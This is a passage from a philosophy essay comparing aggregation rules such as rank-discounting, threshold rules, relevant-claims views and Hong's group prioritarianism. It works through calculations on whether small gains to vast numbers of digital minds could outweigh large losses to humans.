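Without replication invariance, a rule can weight individuals by their position in the whole population, counting up from the worst off. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, develop a rule of this kind called *rank-discounted utilitarianism*. If w₁ is the well-being of the worst-off individual, w₂ that of the second worst off, and so on, it ranks outcomes with the same population by

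g(w₁) + g(w₂)/ρ + g(w₃)/ρ² + … + g(wₙ)/ρⁿ⁻¹.

The discount factor ρ is greater than 1, so each position gets less weight than the one below it. The geometric Gini rule is the case where ρ = 2 and g(w) = w. As ρ approaches 1, the rule approaches ordinary prioritarianism (or utilitarianism, if g is linear). As ρ grows without limit, it approaches leximin.

Asheim and Zuber developed rank-discounting with future generations in mind. Economists who evaluate climate policy usually give people less weight the later they live. Rank-discounting gives people less weight only for being better off, so a future generation that climate change makes worse off than the present one gets more weight. Likewise, a digital mind doesn't get less weight because it comes into existence centuries from now.

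### A limit on what numbers can do

However large the population, the weights add up to less than ρ/(ρ − 1). With ρ = 1.01, the total is less than 101 times the weight of the worst-off individual, and each position has at least 1% as much weight as all the better-off positions combined. So when g(w) = w, a loss to one individual outweighs gains to any number of better-off individuals if the loss is at least 100 times as large as each gain.

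In the original example, each human's loss is 400 times as large as each digital mind's gain. The rule therefore rejects the policy however many minds there are, and would do so even if there were only one human. That human's fall would lower the sum by 40, while the minds' gains couldn't add more than 10. (The figures for humans and digital minds in this section are original calculations from the formulas.)

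In later work, Asheim and Zuber show that this feature is essential. They consider rules that fix each position's weight relative to that of the worst-off position. Such a rule satisfies both minimal aggregation and a version of the priority condition only if the second-worst-off position has some weight and every position has at least a fixed fraction of the combined weight of all better-off positions.

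If each mind gains more than 0.1, the verdict can depend on the number of humans. With ρ = 1.01 and g(w) = w, a large enough number of minds can outweigh the fall of H humans from 50 to 10 only if each mind gains more than 40 × (1.01^H − 1). The table gives this threshold.

| Humans who fall from 50 to 10 | Each mind must gain more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 838,000 |
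| 8 billion | A number with about 34.6 million digits |

If each mind gains 1 point, for instance, 52 minds can outweigh one human's fall, but no number of minds can outweigh the same fall for 100 humans. The geometric Gini rule reverses its ranking of (5, 5) and (3, 10) for the same reason. Duplicating both people raises the worse-off half's share of the total weight from two thirds to four fifths, and having ten copies of each raises it to 1,024/1,025. Asheim and Zuber prove that enough copying always makes rank-discounting agree with leximin.

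### The thousandth position

With ρ = 1.01, the individual in position 1,001 has about 1/21,000 of the weight of the worst-off individual. All the positions above the thousandth, however many there are, together have less than 0.5% of the worst-off individual's weight.

Sakamoto considers this a major flaw and gives an example with g(w) = √w and a million people. In the first outcome, everyone is at 100. In the second, one person is at 90, 999 people are at 100 and 999,000 are at 300. The rule prefers the first outcome because the one person's extra 10 points count for about 0.51, while the 200-point gains of the 999,000 count for about 0.035 in total. The rule would make the same choice even if that person were at 99.

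So the rule protects the worst-off humans but gives almost no weight to the rest of humanity. With g(w) = w again, the sum drops by 4,039.8 if only 1,000 humans fall from 50 to 10, and by 4,040 if all 8 billion do. The suffering of the other 7,999,999,000 humans lowers the sum by only another 0.2.

A slight gain to someone worse off can outweigh large losses to people much higher in the ranking. Suppose one digital mind is at 5 and 1,065 others are at 6. A policy would raise the mind at 5 to 5.1, leave the others where they are and lower every human from 50 to 10. Because the minds at 6 push all the humans up the ranking, the humans' combined loss counts for slightly less than 0.1, so the policy counts as an improvement. If the minds at 6 didn't exist, the human loss would count for 4,000. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this drawback. Adding enough people at ranks in between can reduce the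 weight of any loss to those above them to almost nothing.

A much smaller discount factor, such as ρ = 1 + 1/(8 billion), would spread the weight more widely. If humans hold the lowest 8 billion positions, the best-off human has about 37% of the worst-off human's weight. The rule still rejects the original policy at every N, since each mind would have to gain more than about 69 points. But it no longer protects individual humans. If one human fell to 10 while the rest stayed at 50, about 1,090 minds gaining 0.1 each would outweigh that fall. We would also need some reason for choosing this value of ρ other than the current size of the human population.

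Changing ρ can't fully remove the problem. Sakamoto proves that rank-discounting violates ratio aggregation for every ρ above 1. This means that in a large enough population, large gains to a fixed share of the best-off individuals can't outweigh a small loss to the worst off.

The limit on the total weight also affects whether the rule favors creating digital minds. Asheim and Zuber count it as an advantage that adding ever more people at a given level of well-being contributes only a limited amount of value, because this lets them avoid Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", on which a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population with excellent lives. But the same limit can make additional people add very little value. In another of Sakamoto's examples, the rule ranks 1,000 people at a well-being level of 100 above a million people at 99.

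### Adding shortfalls to an average

Sakamoto proposes a different rule, which combines a poverty threshold θ with average well-being. Each outcome gets the score

λ × (sum of w − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average well-being),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and may change with population size. The sum is zero if nobody is below the threshold, and negative otherwise.

With a threshold of 30 and λ = 0.2, the original policy puts each human 20 points below the threshold, which lowers the score by 0.2 × 20 × 8 billion, or 32 billion. Nobody gains more than 0.1, so the average can't rise by more than that, and its contribution to the score rises by less than 0.08. The policy therefore makes things worse at every N, and would do so even with only one human, whose shortfall would lower the score by 4.

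The rule works because it adds up shortfalls but averages everything else. In a population of n, one point of well-being below the threshold counts 1 + n/4 times as much as one point above it. With 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, that is about 2 trillion times as much. For any given population size, the rule is a weighted sum like the prioritarian one, but the relative weight on points below the threshold increases as the population grows.

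λ can take a wide range of values. It must be at least about 0.005 for one human's rise from 10 to 30 to outweigh a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of minds. It can be at most about 0.95 for gains of 20 to a tenth of the population to outweigh a loss of 0.1 to one individual. Sakamoto's proof that ratio aggregation and a priority condition are compatible relies on bounds of this kind.

Above the threshold, humans have no protection from swamping. If they fall only from 50 to 40, their shortfall is zero in both outcomes, so the policy counts as better once there are more than 100 digital minds per human. If they fall to 30, the policy counts as better once there are more than 200. Utilitarianism and Crisp's threshold rule give the same ratios.

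Unlike Crisp's rule, this one gives no absolute priority to those just below the threshold, and replication invariance fails there. Suppose one human falls from 50 to 29.7 and 1,000 minds gain 0.1 each. The shortfall subtracts 0.060 and the rise in the average adds 0.064, so the policy is better. With two humans and 2,000 minds, the average rises by the same amount, but the shortfall subtracts 0.120, so the policy is worse.

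Digital minds that a policy doesn't affect can also change the result, because they are part of the average. Suppose one mind rises from 5 to 5.1 while every human falls from 50 to 30. With no other minds, this change is clearly worse under the rule. But with slightly more than 800 unaffected minds per human, the human loss lowers the average so little that the one mind's gain outweighs it. Only the number of unaffected minds matters under this rule, whereas under rank-discounting their levels of well-being matter too.

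Sakamoto suggests adding more thresholds. A threshold at 50 would protect humans from the start of their fall. But if any threshold is above 100, the digital minds have shortfalls too, and their gains add up without limit. With thresholds at 30 and 150, and half as much weight on the higher one, the gains of about 800 digital minds per human would outweigh the fall from 50 to 10.

Sakamoto worries most that the rule can require terrible sacrifices from one person. The example is a nation called Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. With a threshold of 0 and λ = 0.2, the rule implies that it is better for one person to fall from 0 to −100 if everyone else rises from 100 to 200. The person's shortfall lowers the outcome's value by 20, and the higher average raises it by about 80.

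One possible reply is that well-being probably has upper and lower limits, so such extreme cases may never arise. This reply is weaker for digital minds, which might be capable of much more or much less well-being than humans. Sakamoto also suggests applying a bounded concave function to each person's well-being before averaging, but acknowledges that large gains to people already well off would then count for almost nothing. The Omelas problem is less pressing for humanity as a whole, because shortfalls add up. With a threshold of 30 and λ = 0.2, each mind would have to gain about 40 billion points to justify lowering all 8 billion humans to 10.

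### Capping the total value of small gains

A more direct way to prevent swamping is to put a cap on what small gains can add up to. Suppose gains of less than 1 point count as small, and let S be their sum. We could give them a combined value of

C × (1 − e^(−S/C)),

which is close to S when S is small but never exceeds the cap C. With a cap of 30 points, no number of 0.1-point gains can outweigh even one human's fall from 50 to 10.

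The value of helping one digital mind then depends on how many others get help. If ten minds gain 0.1 each, each gain is worth about 0.098 on average. If a million minds gain 0.1 each, the average falls to about 0.00003, although each mind benefits just as much. Priority for the worse off can't explain this drop in value, because all the minds start at the same level in both cases.

The cap also produces a cycle. Suppose there are one human at 50 and 330 minds at 100.

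1. Lowering the human to 30 costs 20 points. Raising each mind by 0.1 is worth slightly more than 20, so this is an improvement.
2. Lowering the human again, from 30 to 10, and raising each mind by another 0.1 is an improvement for the same reason.
3. Compared with the starting point, the human has lost 40 points and each mind has gained 0.2. The minds' gains are worth only about 27, so the result is worse than where we began.

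A human with this protection could still end up at 10, as long as the loss came in instalments.

Applying the same cap to small losses would endanger humans. A policy that took 0.1 points from each of 8 billion humans to raise one mind by 40 points would count as an improvement, because the humans' combined losses could count for at most 30. If the cap applied only to gains, adopting the original policy with enough minds would make things worse, and so would reversing it afterwards.

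We could avoid the cycle by capping the total value of well-being above some threshold in each outcome, instead of the value of gains. But if trillions of minds were already at 100, their well-being would account for nearly all the value the cap allows. Doubling every mind's well-being would then add almost no value, and lowering human well-being towards the threshold would lose almost none.

A cap on the value of extra individuals would not help at all. Asheim and Zuber describe a rule, originally from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, that multiplies average moral value by a factor that depends on population size. In the original example, the same individuals exist either way, so the factor is the same in both outcomes and the break-even ratio is the ordinary prioritarian one. (A cap on each group's total, produced by applying a concave function to the group as a whole, raises different questions.)

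### Comparing complaints one by one

The complaint model doesn't need a cap because it never adds complaints together. With g(w) = √w, a mind that misses the rise from 100 to 100.1 has a complaint of about 0.005, compared with 3.91 for a human who falls from 50 to 10. The model therefore rules out the policy at every N.

But it also disregards the number of humans. A mind that misses a rise from 100 to 194 has a complaint of about 3.93. Under this rule, it would be better for all 8 billion humans to fall to 10 than for a single mind to miss that gain. Prioritarianism with the same g would accept the humans' loss only if nearly 8 billion minds gained as much. Someone who wants to protect humanity from being outweighed should find this at least as troubling as swamping.

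Cycles are also a problem for the model. In the three-person cycle that Fleurbaey and colleagues found, the largest complaints for each pair of outcomes are as follows.

| Better outcome | Worse outcome | Largest complaint against the better | Largest complaint against the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 15) | (1, 0, 17) | 0.25, third person | 1, second person |
| (1, 0, 17) | (0, 0, 25) | 0.88, third person | 1, first person |
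| (0, 0, 25) | (1, 1, 15) | 1, first and second person | 1.13, third person |

If we start at (0, 0, 25), the third person gives up 8 points to help the first person and then 2 more to help the second. On the square-root scale, neither loss outweighs the corresponding gain, but the combined loss of 10 points is larger than either gain alone.

### Letting only relevant claims add up

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes a different view, Aggregate Relevant Claims, which lets numbers count on both sides only when the claims are similar enough in strength. As in Adler's theory, the strength of a claim depends on both the size of the gain and how badly off the person is. On Voorhoeve's view, we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

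The view explains the common judgments that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could be more important than saving a young adult's life, but that preventing mild headaches couldn't be, however many there were. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey in which 64% of 532 respondents made both judgments. Another 31% thought no number would be enough in either case, and only 4% thought some number would be enough in both. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve thinks people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented.

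Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is relevant by supposing that the person who holds it has as much concern for their own interests as morality permits, and only as much concern for a stranger with the stronger claim as morality requires. The weaker claim is relevant if that person could then put it ahead of the stranger's. Someone may spend their own resources on avoiding paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but they may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

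Critics have called this combination of principles ad hoc. Voorhoeve replies that it is normal to look for principles that fit both confident judgments about cases and deeper moral ideals. The ideals here are that everyone's well-being has equal value, which supports adding claims up, and that each person has a separate life, which supports comparing claims one by one.

Voorhoeve discusses choices about public health, but his test also has a clear result for digital minds. No mind at 100 could reasonably put its own gain of 0.1 ahead of saving a human from a fall to 10. All the minds' claims are therefore irrelevant, and the policy is wrong at every N. On this view, unlike on the complaint model, a single mind also cannot outweigh all 8 billion humans, because the humans' claims are relevant and add up.

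Larger gains can outweigh the human loss, but the change is abrupt. Voorhoeve doesn't propose a number for the relevance threshold, but suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that strength is again a difference in square roots. A mind's claim then becomes relevant when it would gain about 7.97 points. No number of minds gaining 7.9 points each can outweigh the humans' fall, but ten minds per human are enough if each gains 8.

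### Three groups and a change of options

Relevance creates a cycle when there are three groups. Suppose we can do only one of the following:

- save one human from falling from 50 to 10, a claim of strength 3.91
- raise each of 11 digital minds from 100 to 108, with claims of 0.392 each, or 4.32 in total
- raise each of 110 other minds from 100 to 100.8, with claims of 0.0399 each, or 4.39 in total.

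Between the human and the 11 minds, we should help the minds, because their claims are just strong enough to be relevant. Between the 11 minds and the 110, we should help the 110, because their smaller claims are still relevant. But between the 110 minds and the human, we should save the human, because the minds' claims are irrelevant.

A defender can avoid the cycle by saying that relevance depends on which options are available. When all three options are available, the human has the strongest competing claim, which makes the claims of the 110 minds irrelevant, so we should help the 11. If we can no longer save the human, the claims of the 110 become relevant and we should help them instead. Some option is always permissible, but removing the option of saving the human makes helping the 11 impermissible, which violates Alpha.

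The revised complaint model avoids cycles in the same way, by measuring each complaint against the person's best available option. If (1, 1, 15), (1, 0, 17) and (0, 0, 25) are all available, their largest complaints are 1.13, 1 and 1, respectively. The tie goes to (1, 0, 17) because its second-largest complaint is 0.88, compared with 1 for (0, 0, 25). But if we remove (0, 0, 25), only (1, 1, 15) is permissible.

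Voorhoeve defends the dependence on available options against the charge of implausibility. Fleurbaey and colleagues mention Sen and the philosopher Frances Kamm, who also limits aggregation by relevance, among those who deny that every acceptable theory must satisfy Alpha. This position has some merit, because the human's claim is a reason to treat gains of 0.8 as trivial, and that reason seems to disappear when nobody can save the human. It is less clear why a human whom nobody can save should determine which of two groups of digital minds gets help.

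Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's theory requires a cyclic pattern of choice and that the attempt to solve the resulting problems fails. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, argues that every version of the view works only with at most two groups of competing claimants, and urges followers of Scanlon to adopt a solution that doesn't limit aggregation. The two-group limit would be severe in a world with digital minds, since a single policy could affect many kinds of minds by very different amounts.

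### Which condition each rule gives up

All these rules reject the original policy at every N if Sakamoto's threshold is above 10 and at most 100, and the cap on small gains is low enough. For each rule, the table shows the conditions it gives up and a case, using this section's numbers, in which it fails to protect humans.

| Rule | Condition it gives up | A case in which humans lose |
|---|---|---|
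| Rank-discounting, ρ = 1.01 | Replication invariance | One worse-off mind gains 0.1, with 1,065 others between it and the humans |
| Sakamoto's rule, threshold 30 | Replication invariance | The humans fall only to 30, and there are more than 200 minds per human |
| Cap on small gains | Acyclicity | The loss comes in instalments |
| Complaint model | Acyclicity | One mind gains 94 points |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims | Alpha | Each mind gains 8 points, and there are ten minds per human |

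Rank-discounting and Sakamoto's rule also violate separability, because their rankings can depend on unaffected individuals. Yet they are the only rules in the table that rank all outcomes with equal populations without cycles and without depending on which other options are available. Sakamoto's rule is better suited to protecting humanity, since it counts every human below the threshold equally, whereas rank-discounting with ρ = 1.01 nearly ignores everyone above the thousandth position. But Sakamoto's rule gives less weight to human losses above the threshold as the total population grows, so anyone with enough computers could weaken humans' claims by running several trillion more contented minds.

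## Applying the priority function to groups instead of individuals

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, proposes applying the priority function to each group's total well-being, with humans as one group and digital minds as another. Adding contented digital minds would then weaken the claims of digital minds rather than those of humans. Hong developed this rule to explain why super-beneficiaries should not replace humanity, even if well-being is all that matters.

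### Ten super-beneficiaries for one human

Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Hong starts with a future population of 100 humans and replaces them one at a time. With g(w) = √w applied to individuals, a human with a well-being of 50 adds about 7.07 to the prioritarian sum, while ten super-beneficiaries at 5,000 each add about 707 in total. Each replacement therefore improves the population, so the best one has 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans.

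Hong also considers a function that is flat above the highest level of well-being a human can reach. It isn't strictly concave there, so it is not quite a priority function. Each super-beneficiary then counts for no more than the happiest possible human, but ten of them still count for at least ten times as much as the human they replace. *The Monstrous Conclusion* (2024) defends a bounded function because it blocks the claim that, for any population, a single individual with a good enough life would be better. But a bound doesn't block Hong's swaps, because they depend on the number of super-beneficiaries.

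### What an extra life is worth

Unlike the original policy, these swaps change who exists. Adding a constant to g makes no difference when the population is fixed, but when ten lives replace one, the constant is added nine more times, which can change the result.

With g(w) = −1/w, every life has a negative value. A human at 50 contributes −0.02 and ten super-beneficiaries at 5,000 contribute −0.002, so the swap is still an improvement. But a thousand super-beneficiaries contribute −0.2, so replacing the human with them would make things worse. Removing the human without any replacement would be best. These results arise because every extra life lowers the total, however good it is for the one who lives it, and not because the worse off have priority.

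Prioritarians can avoid this, as Adler does, by choosing a level at which an extra life counts as zero. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis 2022) discusses using either the neutral level or a higher "critical level", below which extra lives make things worse. With −1/w, the level can't be 0, because g is minus infinity there. If it is 1, the human contributes 0.98 and the ten super-beneficiaries together contribute 9.998, so the swap is an improvement for a more sensible reason. Hong notes that a critical level would have to be far above even the super-beneficiaries to block the swaps, and then it would be better if nobody existed.

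Once neutral lives count as zero, humans can be outweighed by minds that are barely happy. If the priority function is √w, ten minds at a well-being level of 1 contribute 10 to the sum, while a human at 50 contributes only 7.07. Replacing the human with the ten minds therefore increases the sum, even though total well-being falls from 50 to 10. Philosophers call this kind of result the "desirability of welfare diffusion".

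A prioritarian could refuse to apply prioritarianism to cases like these. Parfit thought that we need other principles when different people would exist in different outcomes. Francis replies that prioritarians care about how well off people are in absolute terms, and that this supports separability even when populations differ. Separability and a few modest assumptions together imply that adding people with sufficiently good lives never makes things worse.

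Most of Hong's replacement argument follows from that. If it doesn't matter who is at which level, one digital mind at 50 is as good as one human at 50. Raising that mind to 5,000 is an improvement, and adding nine more at 5,000 doesn't make things worse, provided such lives are good enough. So replacing the human with the ten super-beneficiaries can't make things worse.

### One total for each group

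Group prioritarianism ranks outcomes by

g(total well-being of digital minds) + g(total well-being of humans).

The more well-being a group already has, the less value a further unit adds, whichever member of the group receives it.

Hong motivates the rule with cases that don't involve AI. In one, a piece of land could become a nature preserve, where 100 polar bears would live with 5 units of well-being each per year, or a shopping mall, which would eliminate the bears and give 1,000 much better-off humans 1 extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, but many people would think it worse to build it. In another case, two groups are now equally well off, but one oppressed the other in the past, and some redistribution still seems right. One could explain these judgments by the value of biodiversity or justice, but Hong prefers to explain them all by fairness between groups.

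Suppose digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. If humans receive a share x, their total well-being is proportional to x and the digital minds' total to 1,000(1 − x). With the square root, we maximise √x + √(1,000(1 − x)). At the best split, moving slightly more to humans adds as much value as it takes away, which happens when (1 − x)/x = 1,000. Humans therefore get 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%.

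With the logarithm, humans get half. Because ln(1,000(1 − x)) equals ln 1,000 + ln(1 − x), the minds' efficiency only adds a constant, which doesn't change the best split. Steeper functions favour the less efficient group. If the function is −1 divided by the group total, humans get about 97%.

If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the square root would give them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Hong finds it striking that this matches the split in Shulman and Bostrom's paper, but they offered those percentages as an example of a compromise, and the match depends on choosing 10,000 as the efficiency ratio.

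Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, though it has some support as a measure of priority among individuals. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK about inequality in life satisfaction, and the median answer implied roughly a sum of the square roots of individuals' life satisfaction. But we can't infer from this how quickly the value of a whole group's well-being should diminish.

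A 0.1% share of the universe's resources could be plenty, but in the replacement case a 0.1% share means that most humans are replaced. With the square root, starting from 8 billion humans, replacing them raises the sum until only about 8 million are left. Starting from 100, as Hong does, the sum is highest when all of them are replaced. If each human has 1 unit of well-being, swapping the last one for ten super-beneficiaries raises the sum from 315.6 to 316.2. Hong concludes that humanity should not be replaced, but the square root protects the group's existence much more than it protects its members.

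### The original policy

The original policy lowers humans' total well-being from 400 billion to 80 billion and raises the digital minds' total from 100N to 100.1N. The table shows how group prioritarianism judges it. (These figures, and the others for humans and digital minds below, are original calculations from the formulas.)

| Function of the group total | Humans' share of resources, if minds are 1,000 times as efficient | When the original policy counts as better |
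|---|---|---|
| Linear (utilitarian) | 0% | More than 400 minds per human |
| Square root | 0.1% | More than about 611,000 minds per human |
| Logarithm | 50% | Never |
| −1 divided by the total | 97% | Fewer than about 999,000 minds in all |

With the square root, the humans lose about 3.91 × √(8 billion) and the minds gain about 0.0050 × √N, so swamping returns once there are about 611,000 minds per human, or 4.9 quadrillion in all. When the square root is applied to individuals, the break-even ratio is 782. The group ratio is the square of that number (before rounding) because the value of the minds' gains now grows only with the square root of N. For any Atkinson function with γ below 1, the group ratio is the individual ratio raised to the power 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.75, the group ratio is about 1.5 trillion.

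If the priority function is the logarithm, the policy makes things worse however many digital minds (N) there are. Raising every mind from 100 to 100.1 increases the minds' total by 0.1% regardless of N, a gain of ln 1.001, or about 0.001. The human total falls by 80%, a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61.

But the number of humans stops mattering too. If only one digital mind existed, its rise from 100 to just above 500 would outweigh the fall of all 8 billion humans from 50 to 10. A much smaller gain could outweigh losses that fall on only some humans. That one mind's rise from 100 to 100.1 would justify lowering almost 10 million humans from 50 to 10, as long as everyone else stayed at 50. Under ordinary prioritarianism with a logarithmic priority function, it would take about 1,610 such gains to justify lowering a single human from 50 to 10.

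If the priority function is −1 divided by the total, the minds' gain is worth about 0.00001/N, which shrinks as more minds benefit. The human loss is worth about 10⁻¹¹. The policy therefore makes things better if 600,000 minds each gain 0.1, but worse if 1.2 million do. This violates reinforcement, since removing 600,000 beneficiaries from both outcomes would turn a bad policy into a good one. The rule protects humans well against trillions of minds, but it gives a lone digital mind's gain of 0.1 about a million times as much weight as the loss to all humanity.

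### Which groups count?

Hong's rule would be ordinary prioritarianism if every individual formed a separate group, and utilitarianism if humans and digital minds formed a single group. The protection for humans therefore depends on how we divide individuals into groups.

Hong suggests that a grouping is relevant if it helps explain large differences in well-being. This rules out grouping people by the number of hairs on their heads. It also rules out the surname grouping in an example from Lyon (2022), *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, where people with surnames from A to M happen to have higher incomes than people with surnames from N to Z, and nothing explains the difference. The division between humans and super-beneficiaries easily passes Hong's test, because being a super-beneficiary explains why someone is so well off.

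Many groupings within the digital population could pass it as well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and those differences might explain large gaps in well-being. With the logarithm, every group whose members rise from 100 to 100.1 adds about 0.001, whatever its size. If digital minds formed 1,611 groups, their gains would outweigh the fall of a single human group. With the square root, dividing the minds into 1,000 equal groups would cut the number needed from 611,000 per human to 611. A developer could bring swamping back by making more kinds of minds. (Dividing humanity into several groups would strengthen its protection in the same way.)

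Hong doesn't offer a full theory of groups and thinks no such theory could be independent of our judgments about fair distribution. Hong's model is David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which says that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A happens. We decide which worlds are most similar partly by asking which counterfactuals seem true. Likewise, we can reject a group made up of everyone with exactly Bob's level of well-being, because it seems obvious that nobody deserves extra help for belonging to it.

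This method is reasonable when the judgments are clear, as they are about Bob. But the dispute here is about whether humans should have special protection from digital minds. Someone who thinks they shouldn't can put everyone in one group, and Hong's method gives that person no reason to change the grouping.

### Creating a group

Group prioritarianism also seems to imply that dividing a group can make an outcome better. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of well-being, and society starts to oppress its bald members slightly, leaving two groups with 500 and 499 units. If the priority function is the square root, the value of the outcome rises from 31.6 to 44.7. Hong finds this absurd and responds with the *Strong Group-Affecting Principle*, on which outcomes that contain different groups are incomparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

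Hong's principle resembles a strict version of the view that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On that version, outcomes with different people are incomparable, so no swap in the replacement argument is an improvement. Hong's principle applies the same idea to groups and leaves many more outcomes comparable.

This theory has some unwelcome results. Oppressing bald people until they become a separate group no longer makes the outcome better, but it doesn't make the outcome worse either. A world of humans alone is also incomparable with a world of humans and super-beneficiaries, so the theory doesn't determine whether anyone should create super-beneficiaries.

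Hong can still hold that super-beneficiaries shouldn't replace humanity once they exist. Humans already exist, so the human group is part of history even if it later dies out. A future in which humans live alongside super-beneficiaries therefore contains the same two groups as one in which super-beneficiaries replace them, and Hong can rank coexistence higher. But if the replacements belonged to a new group each time, no replacement would count as worse. Hong replies that we couldn't create a new group with every replacement, because we would have to treat each one completely differently in social life. This reply may work for ten copies of the same mind, but it is less convincing if developers can design minds as different as humans and cats.

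Hong considers a weaker principle that treats harm to a group as only one consideration among several. It would let us condemn the oppression but leave open whether enough extra well-being could make up for replacing humanity. Hong prefers the strong principle, partly "in the interests of humanity".

### The weight of the past

If group totals include past lives, the strength of a person's claim today depends on how well off past members of their group were. Parfit raised a similar objection to averaging well-being over everyone who ever lives, which would require us to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have children. Under group prioritarianism, we might need to know this to decide which of two equally well-off people should get a chocolate bar, if only one of them is Egyptian.

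Hong thinks this is less troubling than Parfit's case, because giving either person the chocolate still makes things better. Sensitivity to history also explains why a group might be owed reparations after its members have caught up. This is a good reply when one group's past advantage came from oppressing the other, but it doesn't explain why having happy ancestors who harmed nobody should weaken a person's claim.

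In humanity's case, the effect could be large, and the happier past humans were, the less protection living humans would have. Suppose 100 billion past humans had an average lifetime well-being of 20. The original policy would then reduce humanity's total from 2.4 trillion to 2.08 trillion, a loss of only 13%. With the square root, about 57,000 digital minds per human could outweigh this loss, instead of 611,000. With the logarithm, the policy would still be worse at every N, but if the digital minds had no past of their own, they could outweigh the human loss if their well-being rose from 100 to about 115, instead of to 500.

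Past digital minds would matter in the same way. If trillions of happy minds had existed and then been deleted, their well-being would remain in the digital total, and a new mind with a well-being of 5 would have very little claim to help. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows more generally that when the unaffected population is large enough, many rules that don't just add up well-being give nearly the same verdicts as rules that do. In group prioritarianism, when the past total is large, g is almost straight over the range that a policy can affect, so its curvature does less to protect humans.

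### The Few and the Masses

In Hong's most worrying case, the Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal with an okay life. If g is concave enough, Hong's rule ranks creating the extra royal as better.

Neither the square root nor the logarithm is that concave. Suppose there are five royals at 1,000 and the new one would be at 50. With the logarithm, the new royal adds about 0.01, while doubling the Masses' well-being adds 0.69, however many of them there are. But with −1 divided by the total, the new royal adds more than doubling the Masses' well-being does once the Masses' total exceeds about 252,500, as it would with 26 million people at 0.01. The functions that make large digital populations count for less are the ones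 that neglect the Masses.

In one reply, Hong proposes measuring group well-being differently. On Thomas Hurka's "variable value" view, total well-being matters most when a population is small, and average well-being matters most when it is large. If we applied the square root to each group's average, the original policy would be worse at every N. But a group of one mind could still outweigh all humans if its average rose from 100 to about 194.

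*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* describes another possible view, on which only survival and functioning benefit a species. The paper itself defends a view that combines these with the welfare of the species' members. If survival and functioning mattered most, human extinction would be a terrible loss for the group, but a fall from 50 to 10 might count for little as long as human societies kept working.

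Hong's other reply is to accept that the Few should sometimes come before the Masses. Humans are the Few compared with insects. O'Brien points out that if total well-being is what matters, enough animals with barely good lives would be better than a smaller number of much happier people. Always favoring the Masses might therefore mean giving humans' resources to insects, while always favoring the Few might mean giving them to super-beneficiaries. Hong sees group prioritarianism as a reasonable middle ground.

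How much humans benefit from this middle ground again depends on how the groups are drawn. If each species with well-being formed its own group, the logarithm would give humanity no larger a share of resources than each species of beetle, assuming beetles have well-being. If the only two groups were humans and a single digital mind, and the mind could keep turning resources into well-being at a constant rate, the logarithm would give the mind half of all resources. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought a digital mind's well-being might have no clear upper limit.

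### Equal well-being, unequal weight

Although Hong's rule borrows the prioritarian formula, it doesn't always give priority to worse-off individuals. Suppose there are 8 billion humans at 50 and 8 trillion digital minds at 5. The minds have 100 times as much well-being in total, so an extra point for a human counts ten times as much as one for a mind with the square root, and 100 times as much with the logarithm. Taking a point from a mind at 5 and giving it to a human at 50 would therefore count as an improvement, which violates the Pigou–Dalton principle.

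Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can matter more than a large benefit to a worse-off one whose group has more total well-being. Otherwise, digital minds slightly below the average human level could crowd out human needs. But within a group, the rule gives no priority to the worse off, since it adds up well-being as utilitarianism does. Hong says a prioritarian sum within each group would work just as well. This would restore priority to the worse off among humans and among digital minds, but not between individuals in different groups.

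The inequality would arise even if digital minds weren't super-beneficiaries. Hong suggests treating humans as a separate group even if digital minds at the same level of well-being greatly outnumbered them. Similarly, China might give some priority to its Cantonese-speaking minority through schools and news channels. If both groups were equally efficient, each would get half the resources under any strictly concave g. With a thousand digital minds per human, each human would receive a thousand times as much as each digital mind.

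Shulman and Bostrom also mention the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, including disabled people and white rhinos. But we can support Cantonese schools because Cantonese-speaking children learn more in them, without supposing that a Cantonese speaker's well-being counts for more than anyone else's. Hong's rule does give a human's well-being more weight. Hong calls the rule welfarist because only well-being has value under it. Yet it can rank one outcome above another with the same levels of well-being, depending on whether humans or digital minds have the higher levels. It therefore escapes the result that a welfarist ranking that satisfies separability, continuity and the Pigou–Dalton principle must be prioritarian.

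Digital copies of human brains make the problem especially clear. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle on which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Suppose there are 8 trillion digital minds at 100, and a human at 50 moves to a computer without any change in experience. If the copy belongs with the digital minds, then under the logarithm an extra point of its well-being counts only 1/2,000 as much as before. If it belongs with the humans, anyone can enlarge the human group by making more copies. With a thousand copies per biological human, all at 100 and unaffected by the original policy, the biological humans' fall from 50 to 10 would reduce the group's total by only 0.04%, and the other digital minds' gain of 0.1% would outweigh it.

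## How much priority can be justified independently

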